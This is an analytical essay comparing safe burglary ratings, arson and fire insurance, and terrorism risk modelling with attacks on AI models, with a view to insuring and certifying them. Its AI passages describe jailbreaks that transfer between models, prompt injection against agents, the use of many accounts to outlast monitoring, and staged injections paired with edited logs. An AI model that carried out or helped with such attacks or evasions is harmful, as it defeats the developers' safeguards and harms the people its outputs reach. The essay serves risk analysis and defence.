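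Because resistance is rated in minutes, a laboratory can time the attack on the safe, someone else can time the guards, and the owner or insurer can compare the two figures. Michelbacher and Carr write that guards took at least several minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on the distance. They say this is why insurers charged extra to cover furs in a shop window, since a thief could smash the glass and be gone before any guard arrived.

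The hourly watchman shows why the comparison has to allow for a burglar who plans. Suppose burglars overpower him, and the outside station notices only when his next signal fails to arrive. If they strike at a random moment, a 15-minute job has a 75% chance of being finished before that signal is due, and a 30-minute job has a 50% chance. Burglars who have watched the routine will strike just after a signal and have the full hour, so upgrading from a TL-15 safe to a TL-30 may gain the owner nothing.

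Resistance helps even less when nobody will respond to the attack. Michelbacher and Carr describe a bank in Byron, a Californian village of 250 people. Its vault had concrete walls 18 inches thick and iron doors, but the bank had no alarm or watchman, the local police force was extremely inadequate, and telephone service out of town stopped at 7 p.m. One night burglars cut in with an oxyacetylene torch and emptied customers' deposit boxes as well. Eighteen customers made claims, but an appeal court found in a test case that the bank had not been negligent, because no Californian bank in such a small place had a watchman or an alarm.

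### When burglars get better tools

The torch used in Byron was one of the tools that forced insurers to revise their policies. A home policy covered break-ins that left marks made by tools or explosives. For banks and shops, insurers added marks made by electricity or chemicals, because burglars had started to use them. UL deals with the same problem by having separate classes for torches. A TL-30 rating can be accurate for drills and hammers, but it doesn't measure how long the safe would resist a torch. The UL standard for vault doors, which Lasting Safe reproduces, has classes from 15 minutes to two hours, but it excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning metal pipe that can cut through steel.

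Burglars also changed their targets. Among members of the American Bankers Association, burglaries fell from 240 in 1921 to 98 in 1923, while hold-ups rose from 97 to 165. Michelbacher and Carr explain that threatening a few clerks was easier than blowing open a safe, and that cars and better roads helped gangs get away. Total attacks fell, so better safes may have prevented some crimes as well as diverting others. Insurers had not expected the change. Bank burglary policies had included robbery at no extra charge, and by 1919 robbery accounted for two-thirds of the losses.

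In 1851, A. C. Hobbs, an American lock expert in London for the Great Exhibition, picked a lock that the lockmaking firm Bramah had displayed in its window since 1790, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. It took him about 51 hours of work over 16 days. He had already picked a well-known lock by Chubb, another leading maker, in about 25 minutes. Probably few people with Hobbs's ability had seriously tried to pick Bramah's lock during the six decades without a winner that made it look unbeatable. Still, 51 hours was an excellent result for the lock, more than twice what UL's Group 1 requires, and hardly any burglar could have come back undisturbed for 16 days.

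### Points for time, skill and access

Hobbs's time is hard to interpret without also knowing his skill, his tools and that he had permission to keep trying. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, combines such factors in one score. Evaluators give an attack more points the longer it takes and the more expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment it requires. They then compare the total with the level of attacker that the product is supposed to resist.

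Under a widely used version of the scoring table, Hobbs's attack would get 4 points for taking between two weeks and a month, 6 for expertise and 7 for specially made equipment. If we treat the lock's design as public and his access as unlimited, those factors add nothing, and the total is 17, a "moderate" attack. If 16 days of access were moderately difficult to get, the same attack on the same lock would get 4 more points, and the total of 21 would count as "high".

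These points are set by convention. An attack that needs an expert scores 6 points more than one a layman could carry out, nearly as much as the 7 points for an attack that takes up to two months, but no experiment shows that attackers find the expertise and the time about equally hard to obtain. The scheme is useful because evaluators must write down each assumption, so a buyer who expects a different attacker can change the relevant one. For smart cards, evaluators also score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, and this distinction matters a great deal for AI.

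### What carries over to AI models

Rating safes in minutes works partly because forcing a safe is slow physical work. Only a few people can reach one door at once, and a second drill won't halve the time if the first is already in the best place. Attacks on an AI model are much easier to run in parallel. If each attempt takes ten seconds, 1,000 attempts take nearly three hours one after another, but ten seconds if the attacker can send them all at once. Hours of expert attack are therefore a less stable measure of a model's resistance than minutes are of a safe's.

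Burglars also risk capture, and the risk grows with every minute they spend at the safe. Attackers face a similar risk when the developer runs the model on its own computers, provided that somebody is watching. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the developer closes an account after 50 attempts. An attacker with one account has a 22% chance of success, and one with ten accounts has a 92% chance. A certificate for such a model would need to cover the monitoring too, including how hard it is to open another account. People who attack a downloaded model on their own machines can take as long as they like, as the burglars in Byron could.

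A burglar has to repeat the work on every safe, and this condition carries over least well to AI models. If he drills through one TL-30 safe, he will have learned something, but the next one of the same model will still take him a long time. Blaze describes how some makers limit even that advantage. Their safes have relockers, devices that jam the bolts when they detect an attack. A burglar can predict where the relockers are in a mass-produced safe and avoid them, but in some expensive safes the maker places them at random, so drawings of one safe don't reveal where they are in another.

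Electronic locks have made safes more like software in this respect. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report on two researchers, Omo and Rowley, who found two ways to open safes with Securam Prologic locks. One exploits a feature intended for locksmiths and needs no special hardware. Omo said it seemed to work on almost any Prologic lock. A thief who learns the method can apparently open the thousandth safe as quickly as the first, however many minutes its steel would resist a drill. A UL rating for the lock may not help either. A 2016 post by Schneier discussed a new kind of attack that had defeated electronic locks with UL's high-security designation.

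A published jailbreak spreads in the same way. Developers might limit this by giving each customer a different model, as safe makers vary the relockers between safes. The models would have to differ a lot, though, because attacks often carry over from one developer's model to another's.

Developers that run their own models have an advantage over safe makers because they can change a model for all customers at once. A flaw in a lock can remain in every safe that nobody has repaired. Omo and Rowley told Securam about their methods in spring 2024 and kept them secret for more than a year because of legal threats. Each change to a model, however, means that the model in use is no longer the one the testers attacked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's test, whereas a TL-30 safe has the same steel ten years after its test.

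## Arson and fire insurance

No laboratory rates ordinary buildings by how many minutes they would resist an arsonist, the way UL rates safes against burglars. Insurers still cover arson under ordinary fire policies, without knowing how skilled or persistent any arsonist is.

### Which deliberate fires a policy covers

New York's standard policy covers "all direct loss by fire", with a few exceptions such as fires caused by enemy armed forces, rebellion or civil war (New York State Senate, *Fire insurance contracts; standard policy provisions; permissible variations*). It doesn't mention arson, so a fire set by a stranger is covered like any other. Most American states have adopted a version of this policy.

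Policyholders can't collect for fires they set themselves, although no clause in the standard form expressly excludes them. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia* (2011), a California statute frees insurers from paying for "the wilful act of the insured", and courts read it into every policy. Some courts elsewhere have relied on a clause in the form that suspends cover while the risk of fire is increased by something the policyholder knows about or can control.

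The insurer's policy in that case was stricter and excluded intentional loss by "any insured". The parents' adult son, who was an insured because he lived with them, set fire to his bedroom, and the insurer refused to pay the parents. The court assumed for the appeal that they had played no part in the fire. It ruled that the exclusion could not apply to them because it gave them less protection than the standard form, and it cited courts in nine other states that had ruled the same way. The parents' claim depended on who had set the fire and who was claiming, not on whether the fire was deliberate.

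Owners of vacant buildings have less protection against arson by strangers. The New York form suspends cover once a building has been empty for more than 60 days in a row. Homeowners' policies often stop covering vandalism after 30 days of vacancy, and courts disagree about whether arson counts as vandalism. *A Homeowner Policy's Vacancy Exclusion Includes Arson in Florida* (Plitt, 2015) reports that it does in Florida, and Claims Journal (2006) reports the same for New Mexico. A Tennessee trial court found the wording ambiguous and ruled for the owner, according to JD Supra. In a later New Mexico case, a religious organisation won cover for two arson fires in a building it was not actively using. The building still held enough tables, chairs and kitchen equipment for services, so it did not meet the policy's definition of vacant, according to the law firm Deneys.

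### How many fires people set on purpose

American fire departments attended about 343,000 fires in residential buildings in 2024, and 4.7% of them were intentional, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics*. They also attended 111,900 fires in other buildings, of which 11.6% were intentional. Together, that makes about 29,000 intentional fires, or 6.4% of the total. In 2023, intentional fires did $631 million of damage to residential buildings and $349 million to other buildings, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Fire Dollar-Loss Causes (2014-2023)* and *Nonresidential Building Fire Dollar-Loss Causes (2014-2023)*, respectively.

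The share of fires set deliberately depends on which fires an agency counts. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) classed 25% of the 21,041 incidents in its 2024 database as incendiary. State and local agencies choose whether to report to that database, and they probably report suspicious fires more often than cooking fires. Neither agency's figure separates fires set by owners from fires set by strangers, the distinction insurers most need.

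Losses also vary more from year to year than the number of fires does. Deliberate fires in nonresidential buildings cost $212 million in 2019, $631 million in 2020 and $234 million in 2021, while their number rose steadily from 12,000 to 17,700, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Nonresidential Building Intentional Fire Trends (2014-2023)*. The two large fires the agency mentions for 2020 account for about a tenth of that year's increase. Riots in many American cities probably account for part of the rest, since a riot can cause many large fires within a few days.

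### Insuring without measuring the arsonist

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 buildings, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of an arson fire that costs $50,000. The insurer can expect 100 fires and $5 million in claims a year, so it needs to collect $50 per building to cover them. If the fires are independent, there will be between 80 and 120 in about 95% of years. The insurer can learn the average from past claims. A small insurer with 1,000 such buildings would expect one fire a year but would have three or more in about 8% of years.

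Averaging makes insurers' total losses predictable, but it doesn't change the chance of a fire, the damage or anyone's motive. Rating by area and occupancy doesn't directly change these either. It charges more where fires are more likely, so that owners of safe buildings don't pay for dangerous ones. Taken far enough, this leaves some people without insurance. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) cites a government panel's 1968 finding that over 40% of businesses and nearly 30% of residents in very poor neighbourhoods were underinsured because they had trouble getting cover.

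Limits on coverage for vacant buildings lower the chance that an insured building is attacked. Nobody is inside an empty building to notice an intruder, and 41% of deliberate residential fires from 2008 to 2010 were in vacant buildings, according to Claims Journal's *41 Percent of Intentionally Set Residential Fires Occur in Vacant Buildings* (2012). The limits keep many of these fires out of the insurer's claims and give owners a reason to keep their buildings occupied. Another clause in the standard policy encourages owners to limit the damage by excluding losses caused by their failure to take reasonable steps to save the property.

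Requiring an insurable interest reduces the motive for arson. An insurable interest is a financial stake in the property, which means the policyholder loses money if it burns. An owner has one, and so does a bank that has lent money against the building, up to the amount of the debt. A passer-by has none, so he would profit from any fire if he could insure the building. Under the New York form, the insurer therefore pays no more than "the interest of the insured", whatever sum appears on the policy.

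Limiting the insured value also reduces the motive for arson, because even a genuine owner can profit from a fire if the payout is too high. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Role of the Insurance Industry in Dealing with Arson-for-Profit* (1979) describes a building in Tampa that cost its buyer $30,000 and was insured for $290,000 when it burned in a deliberate fire. Leaving aside the risk of prison, an owner who paid $5,000 to have such a building burned would profit on average unless insurers refused at least 88% of these claims. With a $30,000 policy, he would lose money even if insurers paid every claim.

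Investigation also weakens the motive for arson by making an arsonist's claim less likely to succeed, but it costs money, and fire destroys much of the evidence. Of the 15 large insurers that the subcommittee questioned, 11 replied that they fully investigated every suspected arson, whatever the cost, but four admitted that they might settle with a suspected arsonist if an investigation would cost too much. Five did not require their claims staff to be trained in detecting arson, and none regularly inspected buildings before insuring them.

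Claims records help an insurer to recognise owners who may have a motive for arson. The New York State Senate's *Anti-arson application* lists questions that the state's insurance regulator should consider putting to applicants, covering recent sale prices, unpaid taxes, overdue mortgage payments, building code violations and at least five years of previous losses. An insurer can cancel the policy if the applicant lies about something important, but it can catch lies about past fires only if other insurers share their records. Sharing records was difficult in the 1970s. A Minneapolis man who had burned more than 100 buildings told the US Senate that many states' laws discouraged insurers and police from exchanging information about arson, according to the subcommittee report *Arson in America* (1979).

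### Less care once the policy is signed

Most moral hazard involves no crime. Suppose that sprinklers cost $1,000 a year to maintain and reduce a building's expected fire losses by $1,500 a year. An uninsured owner has a good reason to maintain them, but an owner whose insurer pays for every loss and charges the same premium either way saves $1,000 a year by neglecting them.

The insurer can restore the incentive by leaving part of each loss with the owner, but in this example it would have to leave two-thirds, which defeats much of the purpose of insurance. It can instead reduce the premium by more than $1,000 for working sprinklers, but then somebody has to check that they work for as long as the policy runs.

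People do respond to such incentives. Ellen and colleagues cite a 2015 Israeli study, which estimated that each additional $100 of car insurance cover led to 1.7% more accidents, and a 2017 American study, which found that fires, including suspicious ones, became more common where house prices fell, since the cost of replacing a house could then exceed its market value. Some of those homeowners may well have wanted the event they were insured against, which presumably wasn't true of most of the drivers.

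### The fires of the 1970s

American insurers had long discriminated against Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and after the Detroit uprising of 1967 they threatened to leave the inner cities, according to Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns*. In 1968 Congress authorised Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, which states set up to cover owners whom private insurers had turned down. Each state's insurers shared its plan's losses, and in return Congress offered them reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against riots. Ellen and colleagues report that 26 states had plans by 1970 and that the plans had insured over 5.7 million properties by September 1977.

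Many plans insured a building for the cost of replacing it, minus depreciation. In neighbourhoods where prices had collapsed, this could be far more than anyone would pay for the building. Ellen and colleagues set out the landlord's choice in a simple model, in which he keeps a building going for as long as the rent left after maintenance exceeds his fixed costs, such as taxes and the mortgage. Suppose that this rent is $10,000 a year and shrinks by 5% a year, that the fixed costs stay at $6,000, and that the landlord discounts future money at 10% a year. He will abandon the building after 10.2 years, and its value to him today is

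∫ e^(-0.1t)·(10,000·e^(-0.05t) - 6,000) dt ≈ $13,900,

where t runs from 0 to 10.2 years. If the plan insures the building for $60,000, a fire today brings him about $46,000 more than he could earn by keeping it. The model leaves out the risk of getting caught, but in the 1970s that risk was small.

Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* describes a more extreme real case, in which a landlord bought a building for $5,000. Its fire policy would pay more than 50 times that amount, and in 1976 he hired a local handyman to set it on fire.

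Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the plans in *Arson-for-Profit* (1978). The report identified inadequate investigation, excessive cover and insurance for almost anyone who asked as causes of the problem. Three of the nine plans GAO visited never refused the amount of cover an owner requested. The Illinois plan rejected only one applicant in 100. Most plans also had to give 30 days' notice before cancelling a policy, so a dishonest owner had a month to burn the building while it was still insured.

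Officials disagreed about the remedy. *Arson in America* quotes a federal insurance official who wanted the plans to fight arson by reviewing claims and prosecuting culprits, not by screening applicants. He had some reason to worry about screening, since the plans were needed because private insurers had refused applicants. Many plan managers replied that prosecution alone could not work. Limiting the payout avoids much of this dispute, because it removes the reward for arson without excluding a neighbourhood. Maryland's plan began limiting cover to the estimated market value in 1976, and its fire losses fell substantially. This is only one state, with no comparison group, but the fall is what we would expect if landlords compare the payout with what the building is worth.

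### How much of the burning was due to insurance?

The historian Bench Ansfield argues in *Born in Flames* (2025) that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance money, although many people blamed the residents (Temple University, 2025). An estimated 250,000 people lost their homes in the Bronx alone (PhillyVoice). Ansfield stresses the gap between high insurance payouts and falling property values, and calls the evidence against landlords "unequivocal" (quoted in *Who Burned the Bronx?*, The New Republic).

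The case against individual landlords is stronger than the statistical case against the FAIR plans. GAO found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson. A Massachusetts official estimated that the state's plan was involved in 40% of arson but wrote only 15% of fire insurance. By that estimate, arson was nearly four times as common under the plan as under other insurers for the same amount of business. But the plan insured buildings that other insurers had refused, so it would have had more arson than they did even if no owner had burned a building for money.

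Ellen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the plans from the effect of the neighbourhoods. They compared changes after 1968 in neighbourhoods that private insurers had left between 1940 and 1967 with changes elsewhere in the same cities. They then compared that difference between states that introduced plans early and states that did not. The plans led to an average loss of 313 pre-war homes per census tract, or 29.8% of the 1950 stock. The effect was large for rented homes and small for owner-occupied ones, which fits the arson explanation, because people who live in their own homes have more to lose from a fire. The researchers found no effect when they used the departure of law firms instead of insurers.

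The evidence on fires is weaker. Cities in states with early plans had 32% more building fires after 1968 than the other cities' experience would predict. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 68%, and the count includes fires caused by accidents and neglect as well as arson. A summary by the Philadelphia Fed describes a vast reduction in fires after reforms in 1980 made the plans less generous. But the estimated increase for the years after 1980 is still about 15%, and it is so uncertain that it is consistent with anything from no effect to a large one.

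Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010) puts more weight on government policy and cuts in fire protection. Some evidence suggests that the plans were not the only cause. Ellen and colleagues cite an estimate that incendiary fires rose 270% between 1964 and 1974, a period that begins four years before Congress authorised the plans. The stock of pre-war housing also fell in cities without early plans. The two explanations are compatible, since high payouts could have led to more fires while cuts in fire protection let each fire do more damage. The plans probably made a bad situation considerably worse, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the fires.

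### What kind of arson is an attack on an AI model?

Prompt injection by an outsider is closest to arson by a stranger. The attacker has no claim on the policy, so the size of the payout doesn't affect his motive. If such attacks were scattered and independent, an insurer could price them from past claims, as it does arson, without measuring anyone's skill.

Breaches of AI agents are less independent than fires. An arsonist has to visit every building he burns, while in the prompt-injection competition one template, slightly reworded, worked against nine different models. Suppose that the insurer with 100,000 buildings covers 100,000 AI agents at the same rates, and that each year there is a 1% chance that someone discovers an attack that breaches 5% of them. The average number of claims rises from 100 to 150 a year, so premiums need to rise by only half. But in the year of the discovery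 the insurer would owe $250 million on top of its usual $5 million. Years could pass before that happened, and the insurer would have no way to estimate the 1% chance from its claims data for those years.

A jailbreak is more like a fire that a tenant sets in the landlord's building. The developer gave the user access to the model but didn't want him to misuse it. If the developer is insured against claims from people the user harms, the user receives none of the money. As in the Californian case, coverage would depend heavily on the wording of an exclusion. A policy would still cover most jailbreaks if it excluded deliberate acts by the developer, but hardly any if it excluded deliberate acts by any user.

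A badly designed insurance policy against jailbreaks could give the policyholder a reason to cause one, just as fire insurance can give an owner a reason to commit arson. Suppose an insurer promised a company $10,000 whenever anyone jailbroke its chatbot. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker with its toolkit $58, so a dishonest company with a chatbot that weak could collect about 170 times what it spent by arranging the attack itself. The loss rate would then depend more on the payout than on the model. Fire insurers would address this by paying only for a proven loss, and only to someone who had suffered it.

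That rule doesn't stop a company from staging a loss. It could arrange a prompt injection that makes its own agent send money to an accomplice, then claim to be the victim. Investigators would have one advantage over fire investigators, because computer logs can survive an attack that leaves no physical trace. But the insured company usually keeps those logs and could edit them if it were dishonest.

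A developer that takes less care after buying liability insurance is like a building owner who lets his sprinklers rust. The insurance pays the victims, so a high limit doesn't give the developer a reason to want harm, the way high payouts gave landlords in the Bronx a reason to hire arsonists. But the developer can still save money by testing less or by cutting the staff who watch for misuse. The harm may also fall almost entirely on outsiders, whereas an owner who neglects his sprinklers risks his own building.

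An AI insurer could borrow the fire insurance clause that suspends cover while the policyholder knowingly increases the hazard, and apply it to a developer that switches off a filter or stops monitoring accounts. Enforcing it would be difficult. A fire inspector can see that a building is empty or that its sprinklers have rusted, but a change to a model can weaken its resistance to attack without altering how it behaves for ordinary customers. The insurer would therefore have to pay a red team to attack the model again after every important update.

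## Terrorism insurance: modelling an attacker who responds

Insurers can price arson from past claims because thousands of arsonists act separately and most of their fires are small. Terrorist attacks that cause large insured losses are rare, so insurers have very few claims to average. Those claims may also be of little use in predicting the next attack, because the people planning it may spend years choosing a target and watching how it is guarded.

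### Cover before and after September 2001

For years, insurers sold terrorism cover without working out how likely an attack was. Gordon Woo explains in his 2002 paper, *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, that supply and demand set the price. Woo worked for Risk Management Solutions, a company that models catastrophes for insurers. He writes that two precautions made the business possible in Europe and Asia. Insurers surveyed the security of sites to weed out the worst risks, and they added up their policies to limit what any single attack could cost them.

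An insurer can limit its exposure to terrorism without knowing how likely an attack is. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of capital covers 40 office buildings for $50 million each. If the buildings are in 40 different cities, one bomb can cost it at most $50 million. If they are all within reach of the same bomb, it could lose $2 billion, which is twice its capital and could ruin it.

Before September 11, 2001, standard commercial insurance policies in the United States covered terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). The attacks that day cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. Afterwards, insurers and reinsurers began to exclude terrorism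 from commercial policies.

Banks would not finance large buildings without the cover. *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, from the Real Estate Roundtable (RER), puts the value of property deals that stalled or collapsed over the next 14 months at more than $15 billion. RER lobbies for the property industry and wants federal support to continue, so its figure may be too high. Investors were wary too. Woo cites a suggestion that a terrorism catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose money if a specified kind of attack happens, would have to pay between 12% and 20% a year. He objected that this range was not based on any quantitative analysis of the risk.

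### From a ranking of targets to a probability

Woo's model was meant to supply that analysis. He aimed to estimate the chance of losses from terrorism, not to predict the next attack. Seismologists can similarly estimate the chance that a set of Californian buildings will suffer a given loss within a year, even though they cannot say when the next large earthquake will strike. Engineers could already estimate the damage from a particular bomb or plane crash. The difficult part was estimating where terrorists would strike and how often.

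The model starts with expert opinion. Terrorism experts sort American cities into tiers and targets into types, such as skyscrapers, bridges and nuclear plants, and rank both by their attractiveness to al-Qaeda. They consider a target's symbolic value, how well people in the Middle East know its name, and the deaths and economic damage an attack would cause. To turn the ranks into numbers, Woo uses Fechner's law, a rule from psychology that links equal steps in perception to equal ratios in whatever people are perceiving. Each step down the ranking therefore divides a target's value to the attacker, U, by a constant factor:

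log U = k0 - k1·C - k2·T,

where C is the city's tier, T is the rank of the target type, and k0, k1 and k2 are constants.

Woo then uses game theory to turn the targets' values into probabilities of attack. Al-Qaeda wants its attack to succeed wherever the defenders put their guards, so it chooses among targets at random, with probabilities such that the defenders gain nothing by moving guards between targets. This happens when the product P·U·m is the same for every target, where P is the chance that al-Qaeda chooses the target and m is the amount by which one more unit of defence would lower an attack's chance of success.

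The most valuable targets usually have strong defences already, so an extra guard achieves less there. Woo assumes that m is proportional to U^(-λ) for some positive constant λ, so P is proportional to U^(λ-1). Suppose three targets have values of 4, 2 and 1. An attacker who ignored the defences and chose in proportion to value would pick the most valuable target 57% of the time and the least valuable 14% of the time. With λ = 1.5, those figures become 45% and 23%. The most valuable target is still the most likely to be attacked, but some of the risk has moved to the others.

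Combining the two steps gives

log P = a - b1·C - b2·T.

If the logarithms are to base 10 and b1 is 0.3, a target in one tier of cities is half as likely to be chosen as a similar target in the tier above. The formula resembles the Gutenberg-Richter law, which relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude. Woo considered its simplicity an advantage because an insurer has to estimate only b1 and b2. He proposed using data where they exist and expert judgement where they are sparse, which meant relying mostly on judgement for large attacks in the United States.

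### Security that tightens and relaxes

Woo thought that an act of macroterrorism, his term for an attack that causes more than $1 billion of loss or 500 deaths, makes another less likely for a time. Insurers often assume instead that disasters arrive at a constant average rate, whether or not one has just happened. After a macroterrorist attack, governments tighten border controls and watch suspects more closely, so terrorists have good reason to wait until the public loses interest and security relaxes. They may also need to rebuild their resources, and they have less need of publicity.

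In the simplest version of the model, security is either relaxed or strict, and large attacks succeed only when it is relaxed. They then happen at a rate of u per year, and each one makes security strict. Strict security erodes at a rate of v per year. In the long run, security is relaxed for a share v/(u+v) of the time, and the average number of successful attacks per year is

uv/(u+v).

Suppose an attack succeeds after an average of two years of relaxed security (u = 0.5), and strict security lasts an average of four years (v = 0.25). There will then be one successful attack every six years on average. If the government can keep security strict for an average of eight years, there will be one every ten years.

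The yearly risk varies much more than these averages suggest. In the six-year example, the chance of a successful attack in the next 12 months is 39% when security is relaxed but only 5% just after an attack. An insurer that charged the same premium every year would charge far too much just after an attack and far too little when security is relaxed. In this model, American insurers withdrew in late 2001 when the risk of another successful attack was unusually low. They may still have been right to withdraw, since they had just taken a very large loss and nobody knew u or v.

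Insurers could also avoid much of this problem by selling very short-term policies and repricing them often, as they do for ships in war zones.

### Earthquakes do not look for the weakest building

Woo points out that terrorists can choose the weakest building in a region. An earthquake may damage a building at its weakest part, but where it strikes doesn't depend on which building is weakest. Terrorists can also move, unlike faults and coastlines, so the geography of the risk changes with the defences.

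A security measure can reduce risk less when an attacker responds to it. Suppose a region has ten similar buildings, and protecting a building cuts the chance that an earthquake or attack there causes serious damage from 50% to 10%. The owners protect nine of them. If an earthquake strikes one of the ten at random, the chance of serious damage is 14%. A terrorist who knows which building is unprotected will attack that one, so the chance is still 50%.

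The nine owners are safer, so an insurer that covers only their buildings can afford to give them a discount. An insurer that covers all ten would be giving nine discounts while expecting the same loss as before. In practice, protection does reduce the total expected loss, because terrorists may not know which building is weakest, or may have to settle for a target whose loss does less harm. Woo also expected pressure from security services to limit al-Qaeda's choice of weapons and push it towards things that were ready to use, such as hijacked aircraft and propane tankers.

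Attacks on AI models can shift between targets in the same way. An attacker who would accept help from any of the four models in FAR.AI's comparison needs to spend only $58, the cost of jailbreaking the weakest, so doubling the cost of jailbreaking the strongest would not affect him. It would affect an attacker who needs abilities that only the strongest models have. A certificate for one model may therefore be a good guide to its developer's losses but of little use to a regulator estimating the total harm from misuse.

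### An attacker with patience

Woo's model allows for attackers who respond to defences. A simpler formula, which the US Department of Homeland Security had used, multiplies three estimates:

risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds, given that it occurs × consequences of success.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this method is suitable for earthquakes and machine failures but not in general for terrorism. One of their reasons is that the attacker may know the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are too hard. He would then carry out the third, and the ranking would be wrong because he had seen it. Another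 attacker might trust the experts and carry out whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed. Even a random ranking would then turn out to be correct.

The same problem could affect AI certificates that list the attacks a model has withstood. Buyers can see from the list what the test covered, but attackers can also use it to skip methods that don't work. Keeping the list secret would protect the developer but make the certificate much harder to check.

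In Brown and Cox's next example, the attacker need not have seen the defender's analysis. The chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day, as guards change shifts or equipment breaks down. The attacker watches and strikes only when that chance reaches a threshold p. An attack's "probability that it succeeds, given that it occurs" then depends on how long he is willing to wait.

For example, suppose each day's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, independently of other days. An attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance of at least 50% strikes on day two on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% strikes on day ten on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The target and its defences are the same in all three cases, so an analyst who inspects only the target cannot tell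 which success rate applies.

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can also wait for a new jailbreak or for an update that weakens a safeguard. A company that counts attacks would see fewer from patient attackers, but a larger share would succeed.

### An attacker who investigates first

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and both sides know this. A successful attack kills one million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, which reduces the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget between both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so measures that reduce deaths don't affect his choice.

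Suppose an attacker can choose between attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, and attack B, which has a 60% chance. A standard analysis predicts that he will choose B and recommends defending only against B. But if he can find out for certain beforehand whether B will work, he will carry it out if it will and try A if it won't.

Defending only against B saves 900,000 lives in the 60% of cases where B works, or 540,000 on average. Splitting the budget saves 800,000 lives in those cases and in the 12% of cases (40% × 30%) where the attacker turns to A and succeeds, or 576,000 on average. The table also includes the results for an attacker who cannot investigate and chooses B.

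| Expected lives saved | Attacker cannot investigate | Attacker can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| Defend only against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split the budget | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The original estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the defender who relied on them still made the wrong choice because he didn't consider that the attacker might learn something before acting. This matters only if what the attacker learns could change his choice. If his investigation could only move B's chance to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, he would choose B whatever he found, and the standard advice would be right.

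The chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% when the attacker can investigate both attacks fully. Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, because the attacker gives up if neither attack will work. He does make an attempt only 72% of the time, but every attempt succeeds. An attacker who couldn't investigate would always make an attempt, and would succeed 60% of the time.

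AI models are often easy to investigate. An attacker can download an open model and test attacks privately, or try them on their own account before using them on someone else's agent. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.5 was a clearly better attacker when it could test its attacks first. A tester who allows only one attempt, with no practice, measures the risk from an attacker who cannot investigate.

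### The case for keeping probabilities

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who defended the three-part formula and called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues assumed that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, and they thought terrorism was not fundamentally different from natural or engineered hazards in this respect. An analyst who doesn't know what the attacker will do can still express that uncertainty as a probability and update it as new information arrives.

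Brown and Cox's own example gives this view some support, because the better answer of 576,000 also comes from multiplying probabilities. If the defender doesn't know whether the attacker can investigate, and puts the chance that he can at r, splitting the budget saves 480,000 + 96,000·r lives on average, which is more than 540,000 when r is above 62.5%. The defender can still use probabilities, but needs an extra one for what the attacker might find out. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model the attacker's future information, but object that the standard method leaves it out.

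They are more sceptical that anybody could know r. They recommend robust optimization, which means listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Defending only against B leads to 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker cannot investigate and 180,000 if he can investigate B. Splitting the budget leads to 120,000 and 144,000 respectively. The robust choice is therefore to split, since its worst case is 144,000 expected deaths rather than 180,000, but if the attacker turns out to be unable to investigate, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only against B.

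Robust optimization seems a sensible way to place guards when the attacker's knowledge is unknown. It is less helpful to an insurer, who has to set a premium. A premium based on the worst case might be so high that nobody would buy the policy, and any lower premium implies a judgement about how likely the worst case is. Woo accepted that calculations of terrorism risk inevitably involve subjective probabilities, and wanted those probabilities to come from people who had studied terrorist groups around the world.

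### A government promise above the insurers

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 without waiting for better models. The act set up a backstop, a government promise to bear losses above what private insurers can carry. According to the Federal Insurance Office, insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. The act doesn't fix the price, and customers may decline the offer.

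The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies the act as terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, generally do its damage in the United States, cause at least $5 million of insurance losses, and form part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government. Certification therefore depends on the attacker's motive as well as the damage. If an employee blew up a factory over a private grudge, the loss would not qualify, even if the damage were the same as from a terrorist's bomb.

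After certification, three figures determine who pays:

- Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in the calendar year before the government pays anything.
- Each insurer bears its own losses up to a deductible of 20% of the previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.

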